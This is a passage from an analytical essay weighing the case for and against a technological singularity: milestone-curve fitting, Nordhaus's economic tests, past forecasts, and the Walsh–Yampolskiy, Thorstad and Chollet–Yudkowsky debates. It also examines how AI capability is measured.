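No rule determines what counts as one milestone. Modis treats the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as a single event. If he had separated them, the milestones of the twentieth century would appear much closer together. The dates are also imprecise. Modis puts the extinction of the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago, while Panov puts it at 66 million.

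Recent events also make up a large share of the list, with nine of Modis's 27 milestones falling within the last 11,000 years, roughly a millionth of the period he covers. History may really have sped up that much, but people also know far more about the recent past than the distant past, and they care about it more. Printing left abundant records, while most of what happened to microbes over a billion years left none. No one knows yet which recent events will seem important later, and historians a thousand years from now might count the transistor and the internet as one milestone.

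Logarithmic axes then make such a list appear to follow a law. If a list includes about three milestones from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000, and so on back to 10 billion, the gap after each milestone will be roughly proportional to its age. The graph will then be close to a straight line whatever the events were. Drawing 27 dates at random on a logarithmic scale would typically give a fit of about 97 per cent, because the ages differ by a factor of two billion and the errors are tiny by comparison.

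Large errors are hard to see on these axes too. Korotayev's formula puts about 102 million years between the first mammals and the next milestone, but in Modis's list that milestone, flowering plants, comes after 71 million. For the gap after the first stone tools, the formula gives 1.1 million years and the list 1.6 million. The end date is even less reliable. Moving it by 20 years makes no visible difference to a point a million years old, so the last few milestones determine it almost alone. Panov used a different method on his own list and got 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's result.

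Korotayev's main reply is that the two lists are independent. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, shared no sources, and were not trying to fit a hyperbola. This is good evidence that nobody arranged the dates to produce the result, and the fits are tighter than random dates would give. It is weaker evidence that history itself follows the pattern, because two educated people looking for the great turning points since life began would probably both pick a few from geology, a few from prehistory and several from the last few centuries.

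Population growth is a better reply, because measuring it doesn't require deciding what counts as a milestone. More people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people, so a population twice as large adds people four times as fast. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between successive milestones, close to the factor by which Panov's intervals shrank. This feedback is therefore a plausible cause of the human part of the curve.

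There were no inventors in the Cambrian, however, so this cause cannot explain the other four billion years. It also stopped working once richer and better-educated people began having fewer children. A curve fitted without a mechanism cannot be used to predict such a change. Von Foerster's curve fitted almost two thousand years of estimates but began to fail little more than a decade after he published it, whereas somebody who knew what was driving the growth would have watched the birth rate. Potapov responds that every scientific model is approximate and that a real acceleration lies behind this one. That is surely right for human technology, but continued acceleration requires a cause that still operates. Millions of automated researchers could take the place of the missing inventors, as Chan and colleagues argue, but the support for that argument comes from AI research, not from the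 historical trend.

### Nordhaus's tests

Researchers can use economic statistics to look for an approaching singularity without choosing milestones. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. His revised draft (Nordhaus 2017) defines the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year.

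Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one input with the other when relative prices change. If it is below 1, cheap computing eventually makes little difference because labour remains scarce and limits growth. If it is above 1, businesses shift more and more of their production towards the input that is improving fast. Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improved by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth was too high to fit on the chart. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the rate of innovation in this simulation never changes. Nordhaus's singularity therefore doesn't require AI that speeds up its own improvement.

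He first checked whether consumers might produce a milder acceleration by spending more on goods whose prices were falling fast. In data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, they tended to do the opposite, though the effect on growth was tiny. He then applied six tests to production. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of them and dropped the others:

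| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result (2017 draft) | Stanford's result (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous: elasticity close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s peak | Neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive, but reaches 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
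| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has slowly fallen | Dropped because a singularity might lower the ratio |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Productivity growth is hidden by poor measurement | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, including new series such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab rates the evidence as strong for two, mild for four and neutral for six, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An indicator can be rated strong without accelerating, because the lab compares it with what would be likely if it had stayed around its 2010 level. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing to rise at their old pace.

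Productivity growth is the most direct test, and it may be rising. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). That would be a very good year, but it is only one year, and the rate is far below 20 per cent. The lab's tracker still showed no break in the productivity series as of July.

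A more serious weakness of the tests is that they rely on past data. If AI speeds up research inside a few companies first, the effect will show up late in national statistics. Nordhaus also gets his distant dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, and a singularity would break those trends. In an online discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly short run of data and strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. His results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by 2014, but poor evidence about 2040.

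Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, examine expectations of future growth rather than the historical record. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. Their model can explain such spending only if it includes the possibility of a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. This is an estimate of what investors seem to expect, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

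### Predictions that have come due

People have been calculating singularity dates for over a century. Korotayev traces the practice to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Rein Taagepera's 1976 analysis of world economic output pointed to about 2005. Those years passed without a singularity, as did 2004, the date Panov calculated. Several calculations now cluster in the late 2020s, but their agreement is less impressive given how many others produced different dates.

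Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No such intelligence existed by 2023, but whether the means did is arguable, since the term is vague and many of the methods behind today's models existed by then. He also expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed.

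Some of Kurzweil's many other predictions were very good. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. His 2001 essay was too optimistic about hardware. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second, by about 2023. A top consumer graphics card then cost about $1,600 and fell short by a factor of more than 200 at standard precision, though by much less at the low precision that AI systems often use. He also wrongly expected people to dictate most text to computers by 2009.

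Ratings of Kurzweil's accuracy depend on who assesses his predictions. Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 to be correct. Volunteers asked by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to assess the predictions for 2019 judged more than half of them false.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. This seemed extravagant in 1999 and no longer does. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges had five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews, so it remains open. Kurzweil deserves credit for taking this possibility seriously decades before most people did. But a machine that plays chess or holds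 a conversation could arrive under ordinary exponential progress, so even his successful forecasts are weak evidence for a singularity in 2045.

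## The case against expecting a singularity

A missed date discredits a forecast, but an intelligence explosion could still come later. The more serious objections concern the mechanism of recursive self-improvement, and people often confuse three of them with one another.

The most sweeping objection is that a singularity is incoherent or impossible. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluded that some versions are implausible or incoherent and that others would not be singular at all. His criticism is fair for any version that involves a literal infinity. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that could explode. Other sceptics accept that an explosion could happen but say that nobody has given a good reason to expect one. Still others expect AI to speed up research greatly without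 an explosion, because they think each improvement will do less to help produce the next.

If a laboratory fully automated its research, that would prove that anyone who had thought this impossible was wrong. It would not refute sceptics who had expected automation and doubted only that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

### Walsh's arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six arguments against runaway growth. Roman Yampolskiy answered all six in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), which a journal published in 2018. In 2015, Yampolskiy had made arguments very similar to Walsh's, so he was partly disagreeing with his own earlier work.

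Walsh adapts the "fast thinking dog" from Vinge to argue that faster computers will not by themselves produce more intelligent machines, just as a dog is unlikely to play chess no matter how fast it thinks. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that some people with most of their brain missing have nearly normal abilities. But those people still have human brains, and Walsh is surely right about dogs. His argument does little to weaken the current case for an explosion, though, because that case starts with systems that can already do research. Even then, as *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues, what anyone would notice in a speed explosion depends on what has sped up. A researcher who thought a thousand times faster, while experiments ran at the old speed, would mainly notice that the experiments seemed to take much longer.

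Walsh calls his next argument "anthropocentric". Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they had supposed, so he argues that we shouldn't assume growth will take off at the human level of intelligence. Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a person following rules with unlimited paper can compute exactly what an idealised computer can. This doesn't help him, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can compute the same things and shows no sign of an intelligence explosion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better reply, that human-level AI may bring unprecedented opportunities for rapid development. The human level matters in practice because humans currently do the research, and a machine that matches them can take over their work. Walsh is right that nothing guarantees a takeoff at that level, and he allows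 that there may be a tipping point somewhere.

Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument, which he considers one of his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He pointed out that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system would by definition outperform humans at everything, including AI research. That is true, but it assumes that such a system already exists, and Walsh was asking how AI would get there. Yampolskiy concedes that Walsh's argument is probably the strongest of the six objections. Walsh's side of the exchange was more convincing in 2017, but his example is much weaker now because today's models write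 much of the code that AI companies use to build their successors.

Walsh suggests that gains might shrink so fast that even endless improvement would not add up to much, a possibility Chalmers had acknowledged. He also cites Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more scientists understand about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Allen called this the "complexity brake". Even an AI system that improves exponentially might therefore fall behind if the problems get harder faster. Yampolskiy responds with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms keep shrinking but whose sum is infinite. This shows that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling. But the series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20, and such slow growth is an odd model for an intelligence explosion.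 Walsh has the better argument, though neither offers data on how fast returns to AI research fall.

Yampolskiy does better on the limits of intelligence. Walsh mentions the speed of light and quantum uncertainty, and suggests that complex systems may have limits of their own. For example, the size of primate brains seems to limit humans to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter. This is a good answer, and Walsh himself sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum. Yampolskiy's suggestion that physical constants might change during an intelligence explosion is much less convincing. In practice, companies face much closer limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

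### Computational complexity

Walsh's remaining argument is that some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing power makes little difference. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps. In the same time, a computer twice as fast can handle a problem only one unit larger, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle one about ten units larger. If computing power doubles every year, the largest solvable problem grows by just one unit a year.

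Some methods slow down even more as the problem grows. One way to find the shortest route through 20 towns is to try every possible order. Adding a 21st town multiplies the number of orders by 21, so a computer whose speed doubled every year would need more than four years of improvement to solve the larger problem in the time the smaller one took.

No amount of computing power can solve an undecidable problem, so a superintelligent computer could not solve one either. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

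All this is correct, but Yampolskiy replies that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent. Humans can't solve them either, and they still invented computers. Many problems at every level of difficulty are solvable, and a machine could outdo people on many of them.

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper had gone further than Walsh in one respect. He assumed, as most computer scientists do, that some problems are inherently hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and he argued that better answers to them would come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The route problem shows why this is too strong. Trying every order of 20 towns means checking about 2.4 billion billion of them, whereas a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs roughly 400 million steps. No foreseeable hardware upgrade would have helped as much. The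 number of steps still grows exponentially under the newer method, so it too becomes impractical with enough towns.

Walsh acknowledges that complexity theory is largely about worst cases and much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice. In 2006, for example, mathematicians found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points, although no known method could guarantee success on every problem of that size. Walsh correctly replies that the shortcuts have limits too, and that some problems will defeat even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers. Yampolskiy hopes that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine might escape these limits, but a quantum computer cannot solve undecidable problems, and most experts doubt that it could solve the hardest search problems efficiently.

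These intractable problems matter for an intelligence explosion only if improving AI is one of them. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even training a network of three artificial neurons to fit its data perfectly is intractable in the worst case. Developers have since trained networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they only need settings that work well. Yampolskiy therefore has the stronger argument here. Complexity theory shows that no machine could solve every problem, however intelligent it was, but this doesn't rule out an explosion. Each new improvement might still be much harder to find than the last, and only evidence about AI research can show whether it is.

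### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an explosion is physically possible but poorly supported. He attacks a demanding version of the claim, in which the intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude and causes a fundamental break in history. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth:

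1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is possible, or that nothing rules it out, isn't enough.
2. Good ideas get harder to find, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first. Thorstad argues that this is a feature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove it.
3. A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the running time of an algorithm shrinks to nothing and the rest doesn't change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
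4. Growth eventually meets physical constraints, including limited energy and money and the size of atoms.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance.

It is reasonable to place the burden of proof on the claim Thorstad describes, because most things that grow quickly eventually slow down, as population growth did. He is also right that evidence of fast growth today would not meet that burden, because an explosion needs the growth to continue across many orders of magnitude.

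His second reason is weaker than it looks, because research can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI quality takes 50 per cent more research than the one before, but also doubles the number of automated researchers. Each doubling then takes only 75 per cent as long as the last. If each doubling took 150 per cent more research instead, it would take 25 per cent longer than the last, and progress would slow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes rising difficulty in its model and still finds an explosion when the feedback is strong enough. Thorstad knows that such models exist and says that many arguments for a singularity already allow for diminishing returns, but he argues that nobody has shown that returns would stay high enough for long enough to produce one.

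Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, and Thorstad's arithmetic is correct if the slow tenth never changes. But a bottleneck could shrink as AI takes over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research in which humans remain necessary for a diminishing share of tasks. In that model, how much improved technology adds to research capacity depends in the long run on whichever is slower, the growth of effective compute or the easing of the human constraint. An explosion therefore requires the most persistent bottleneck to keep easing fast enough, but not every bottleneck has to disappear at once.

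Thorstad's fifth reason depends heavily on how performance is measured. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured by Elo rating, and every 400 points gained multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Walsh had already noted that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a measure on which intelligence has grown exponentially. Transistor counts are unsuitable because they rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But the recent case for an explosion doesn't depend on such a measure, because algorithmic efficiency and the number of AI researchers that a data centre can run can both grow exponentially, whatever intelligence is.

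### Whether Chalmers and Bostrom meet the burden

Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the two philosophers he set out to answer. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad points out that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

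Thorstad goes through Bostrom's more detailed reasons. He accepts, for example, that an AI system might improve quickly by reading an enormous library, but notes that humanity already has the library and hasn't become superintelligent. No single human has read it all, though, which is presumably why Bostrom found the idea promising. Bostrom's other suggestions, such as a single clever insight that produces superintelligence, seem to Thorstad to be hopes with little evidence.

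Bostrom's fastest model also relied on a misreading of history. He imagined capacity doubling every 18 months under roughly constant research effort, in line with Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If effort had been constant, improvement would have been getting easier as machines got better. But Thorstad cites an economic study showing that the effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that improvement gets harder.

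This defeats Bostrom's historical argument and leaves Chalmers's thesis with very little support. But Thorstad says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is much stronger than his argument supports, because the failure of two defences justifies low confidence in the hypothesis but not certainty that it's false. He accepts that early research can have constant or rising returns, and that falling returns may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An acceleration lasting only a few doublings could be consistent with those concessions and still be very important.

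Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, try to exploit this gap. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak one has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that the weak version is "an entirely different claim", which drops both accelerating growth and intelligence far beyond the human level. He suspects that its defenders are backing away from the original claim.

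Thorstad is right that evidence for the weak version doesn't support the strong one. But he makes the history sound simpler than it was, since Chalmers's own conclusion would be true even if AI improved steadily over decades. The weaker claim also deserves an answer, whatever people call it, and Thorstad's paper contains part of one. He argues that if powerful AI emerges more slowly, rival developers have more time to compete and everyone has more time to learn and react, so it becomes harder to explain how one system could take control of the world.

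Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's numbers warrant some caution. When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter questioned two figures for the return to research in linear programming, a branch of optimisation. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the estimated range should have started at 0.82, not 0.082. The commenter also thought the central estimate should be 1.077, but Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the result of a simpler calculation, 1.66. The corrected range still includes values below 1, at which progress fades, and values well above 1.

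The same commenter doubted that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, because identical copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of one excellent engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company hiring more people soon runs out of excellent ones. Both points are plausible. Copying might work well for the first few thousand researchers and then add less and less, in which case the enormous workforce in Chan and colleagues' calculation would do less research than its size suggests.

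### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that the outside world limits how fast AI can change things. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Reorganising a hospital or a factory around a new technology can take decades, even though a new model may take only months to build. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, largely because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines that had developed around steam power.

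Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use. The developer could have learned how badly the tool would perform only by trying it on real patients.

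The same need for feedback could slow AI itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, because a computer can play millions of games and losing does no harm. A self-driving car cannot learn by crashing millions of times, so its developers have to expand their road tests gradually. If most valuable skills are more like driving than chess, even brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for real-world data.

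In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay, stressing that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. Two months later they wrote a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has automated AI research leading to superintelligence within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was. Their agreement makes the dispute narrower than the titles suggest, but it also means that the historical comparison with electricity cannot settle what would happen after strong general AI.

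Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is very persuasive about the economy but less decisive about what happens inside an AI company. The people who build a new model there can use it the same day, many of their experiments run entirely on computers, and a failed experiment usually hurts nobody. Self-improvement could therefore go a long way before most hospitals or factories had changed. The argument is stronger against the idea that the resulting system would be good at everything, because an AI company can't produce years of experience with patients or customers by running more code. A sufficiently capable system might learn from much less experience, as people do, but AI researchers would first have to develop that ability.

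### What AI results since 2024 have changed

Recent results have weakened the meta-intelligence argument more than the others. In 2016 Walsh could say that people had made every improvement to deep learning by applying their own intelligence, and he thought they might have to program much of superhuman AI "painfully ourselves". Since then, models have gone from failing at school mathematics competitions to solving open problems, and Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the code the company merges. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving one's ability to do it remains valid, but it's no longer a good reason to expect AI to contribute little to AI research.

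Thorstad's claim that more computing power brings only modest gains also looks weaker. The same leap in mathematics suggests that steady improvement on some underlying scale can greatly change what a system can do. But companies achieved those gains by greatly increasing their spending on computers, as one would expect if he is right that progress takes ever more effort.

The newer estimates of the return to research are closer to the evidence that Thorstad asked for than anything in Chalmers or Bostrom. But they use data from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they don't resolve his central doubt. No result since 2024 shows how long progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did all the research and the supply of chips stopped growing, because nobody has run that experiment. Better models also haven't made hospitals like those Narayanan and Kapoor discuss reorganise any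 faster.

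## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure on which intelligence has grown exponentially. Such a measure is easy to supply, but so is one on which the same systems have improved linearly. This is a problem for any claim about proportions. Chalmers, for example, assumes that each generation of AI might be 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, but 10 per cent could be any amount until somebody fixes the units.

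"Twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero, as length does. Celsius has equal units, so the step from 10 degrees to 20 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but its zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Exam marks are even less informative. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but that does not make her 50 per cent better. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses this example to argue that current measures of AI put models in roughly the right order without showing how far apart they are.

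Whether growth is accelerating depends on how it is measured. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 is as fast as going from 2 to 4 in the same time, from absolute growth, where it is as fast as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Measuring absolute growth requires a scale with equal units, and measuring relative growth also requires a true zero.

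### One series of models on four scales

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a capability score for each of 179 models from their results on standard tests. They found that the score also predicts a model's time horizon fairly well. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes 50% of the time. The four models below are spaced roughly evenly on the capability score.

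| Model | Capability score | Score rescaled to match the ECI | Predicted time horizon (minutes) | Possible courses of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 134 | 15 | 2.8 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141 | 46 | 25 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 181 | 281,000 |

The rescaled scores follow the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table uses the June 2024 version of Sonnet as the anchor. The time horizons come from Ho and colleagues' formula, $e^{3.69C-4.58}$, where $C$ is the capability score. The last column is an invented scale that counts the ways a task of that length could go if it involved one yes-or-no decision every ten minutes.

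The capability score and the ECI rise steadily, the time horizon rises exponentially, and the number of possible courses rises faster still, by factors of about 2, 9 and 11,000. GPT-5 is 66 per cent above GPT-4 on the capability score and 20 per cent above it on the ECI, and its time horizon is 48 times as long. If leading models improve by 0.55 points a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a system "10 per cent more capable" than GPT-5 would be about six months ahead of it by the capability score, fourteen months by the ECI and 17 days by the time horizon.

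Capability may not be proportional to the time horizon, although the horizon seems a natural measure because minutes have a true zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The y-axis essay suggests that people take exponentially longer over a task as it gets harder, in which case the exponential curve partly reflects how human completion times grow with difficulty. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code, so a task that took the contractors two hours would take the engineers about twelve minutes.

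The progress is real, and all four scales rank the models identically. But the shape of a capability curve depends on the scale, so it is poor evidence for or against an explosion. Even a quantity that reaches infinity on a certain date would only approach 100 when expressed as a percentage score on a test.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* went further and denied that there was a general quantity to measure. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem and environment. Yudkowsky replied the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

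Chollet's most abstract argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips have eight possible sequences. Any rule for guessing the third flip from the first two will be right in exactly four of them, because each opening pair is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

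The theorem is correct, but it gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In such a world, a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip. Yudkowsky points out that we don't live in such a world, and that in a world with patterns some methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance suits only coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, adapts to a coin with any bias. A person can do that roughly and can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. The theorem applies equally to people, who are still good at many things, so it can't show that machines will not be better. It does show that any measure of general ability must give some problems more weight than others.

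Chollet also argued that an octopus is intelligent at being an octopus and a human at being human, and that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Yudkowsky replies that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. He expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes. Human intelligence is specialised to some degree, but it covers an extremely broad range of tasks. Chollet's conclusion follows only if specialisation prevents a system from becoming much more capable than people over a similar range, and the octopus example doesn't support that.

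His better argument is that intelligence is situated, meaning that abilities develop through a body, a culture and a stock of tools. He says that a brain in a jar therefore cannot become arbitrarily intelligent, and that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky says that there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop normally without company, since children always had it. He adds that AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days of playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case, as chess was for AlphaZero.

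Yudkowsky's own illustration of the power of intelligence supports Chollet's case. He says that someone from 1517 would not recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people today and lacked only the next five centuries of physics and engineering. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like technology. If most human power is techne, a cleverer machine still has to acquire new knowledge and tools, and that may take time. This is a reason to expect a slower explosion, but one would still be possible, since a company's AI researchers would start with all the tools and published knowledge that its human researchers have.

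### Doing without general intelligence

Chalmers anticipated this problem, and his argument needs only some capacity, G, that meets two conditions. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it, and G must correlate, at least loosely, with the other abilities people care about. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. Thorstad allows that such a reformulation may be possible. It removes the need for a single general intelligence, but it makes the argument depend on a correlation between G and other abilities that might not last.

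In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach and proposed a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $V$ is the agent $\pi$'s expected reward in the environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The measure adds up the agent's expected rewards across environments, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

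This measure answers the no-free-lunch argument well, because its weights favour environments with simple patterns. It's much less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion. No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language. The total score also has a ceiling, so a system that had reached more than half the maximum could never become twice as intelligent by this measure, however much it improved in practice. And an AI laboratory is a very complicated environment, so success at AI research would by itself add almost nothing to the total.

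Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a given range of tasks, taking into account what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The measure still requires a specified range of tasks, which is consistent with his earlier view that no system is intelligent at everything.

### How much one number explains

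The ECI is an attempt to find out whether a single number can summarise what current models do. Ho and colleagues start from the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, $C_m$, and the benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and the slope $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With $\alpha_b$ at 1, a capability one unit above the difficulty gives a score of 73 per cent, and two units above gives 88 per cent. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model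 and benchmark, but two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that share tests with both.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The y-axis essay objects that these intervals depend on the choice of curve, and that other curves could fit the scores just as well. Ho and colleagues' own checks supported this, as a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted about as well as their S-shaped curve. The choice probably makes little difference to the broad picture, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

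A more serious difficulty is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress could look like acceleration. Researchers can rule this out only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

A single benchmark score still predicts a lot about how an AI model will do on other benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. It warns that including models released years apart raises such correlations, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at almost everything.

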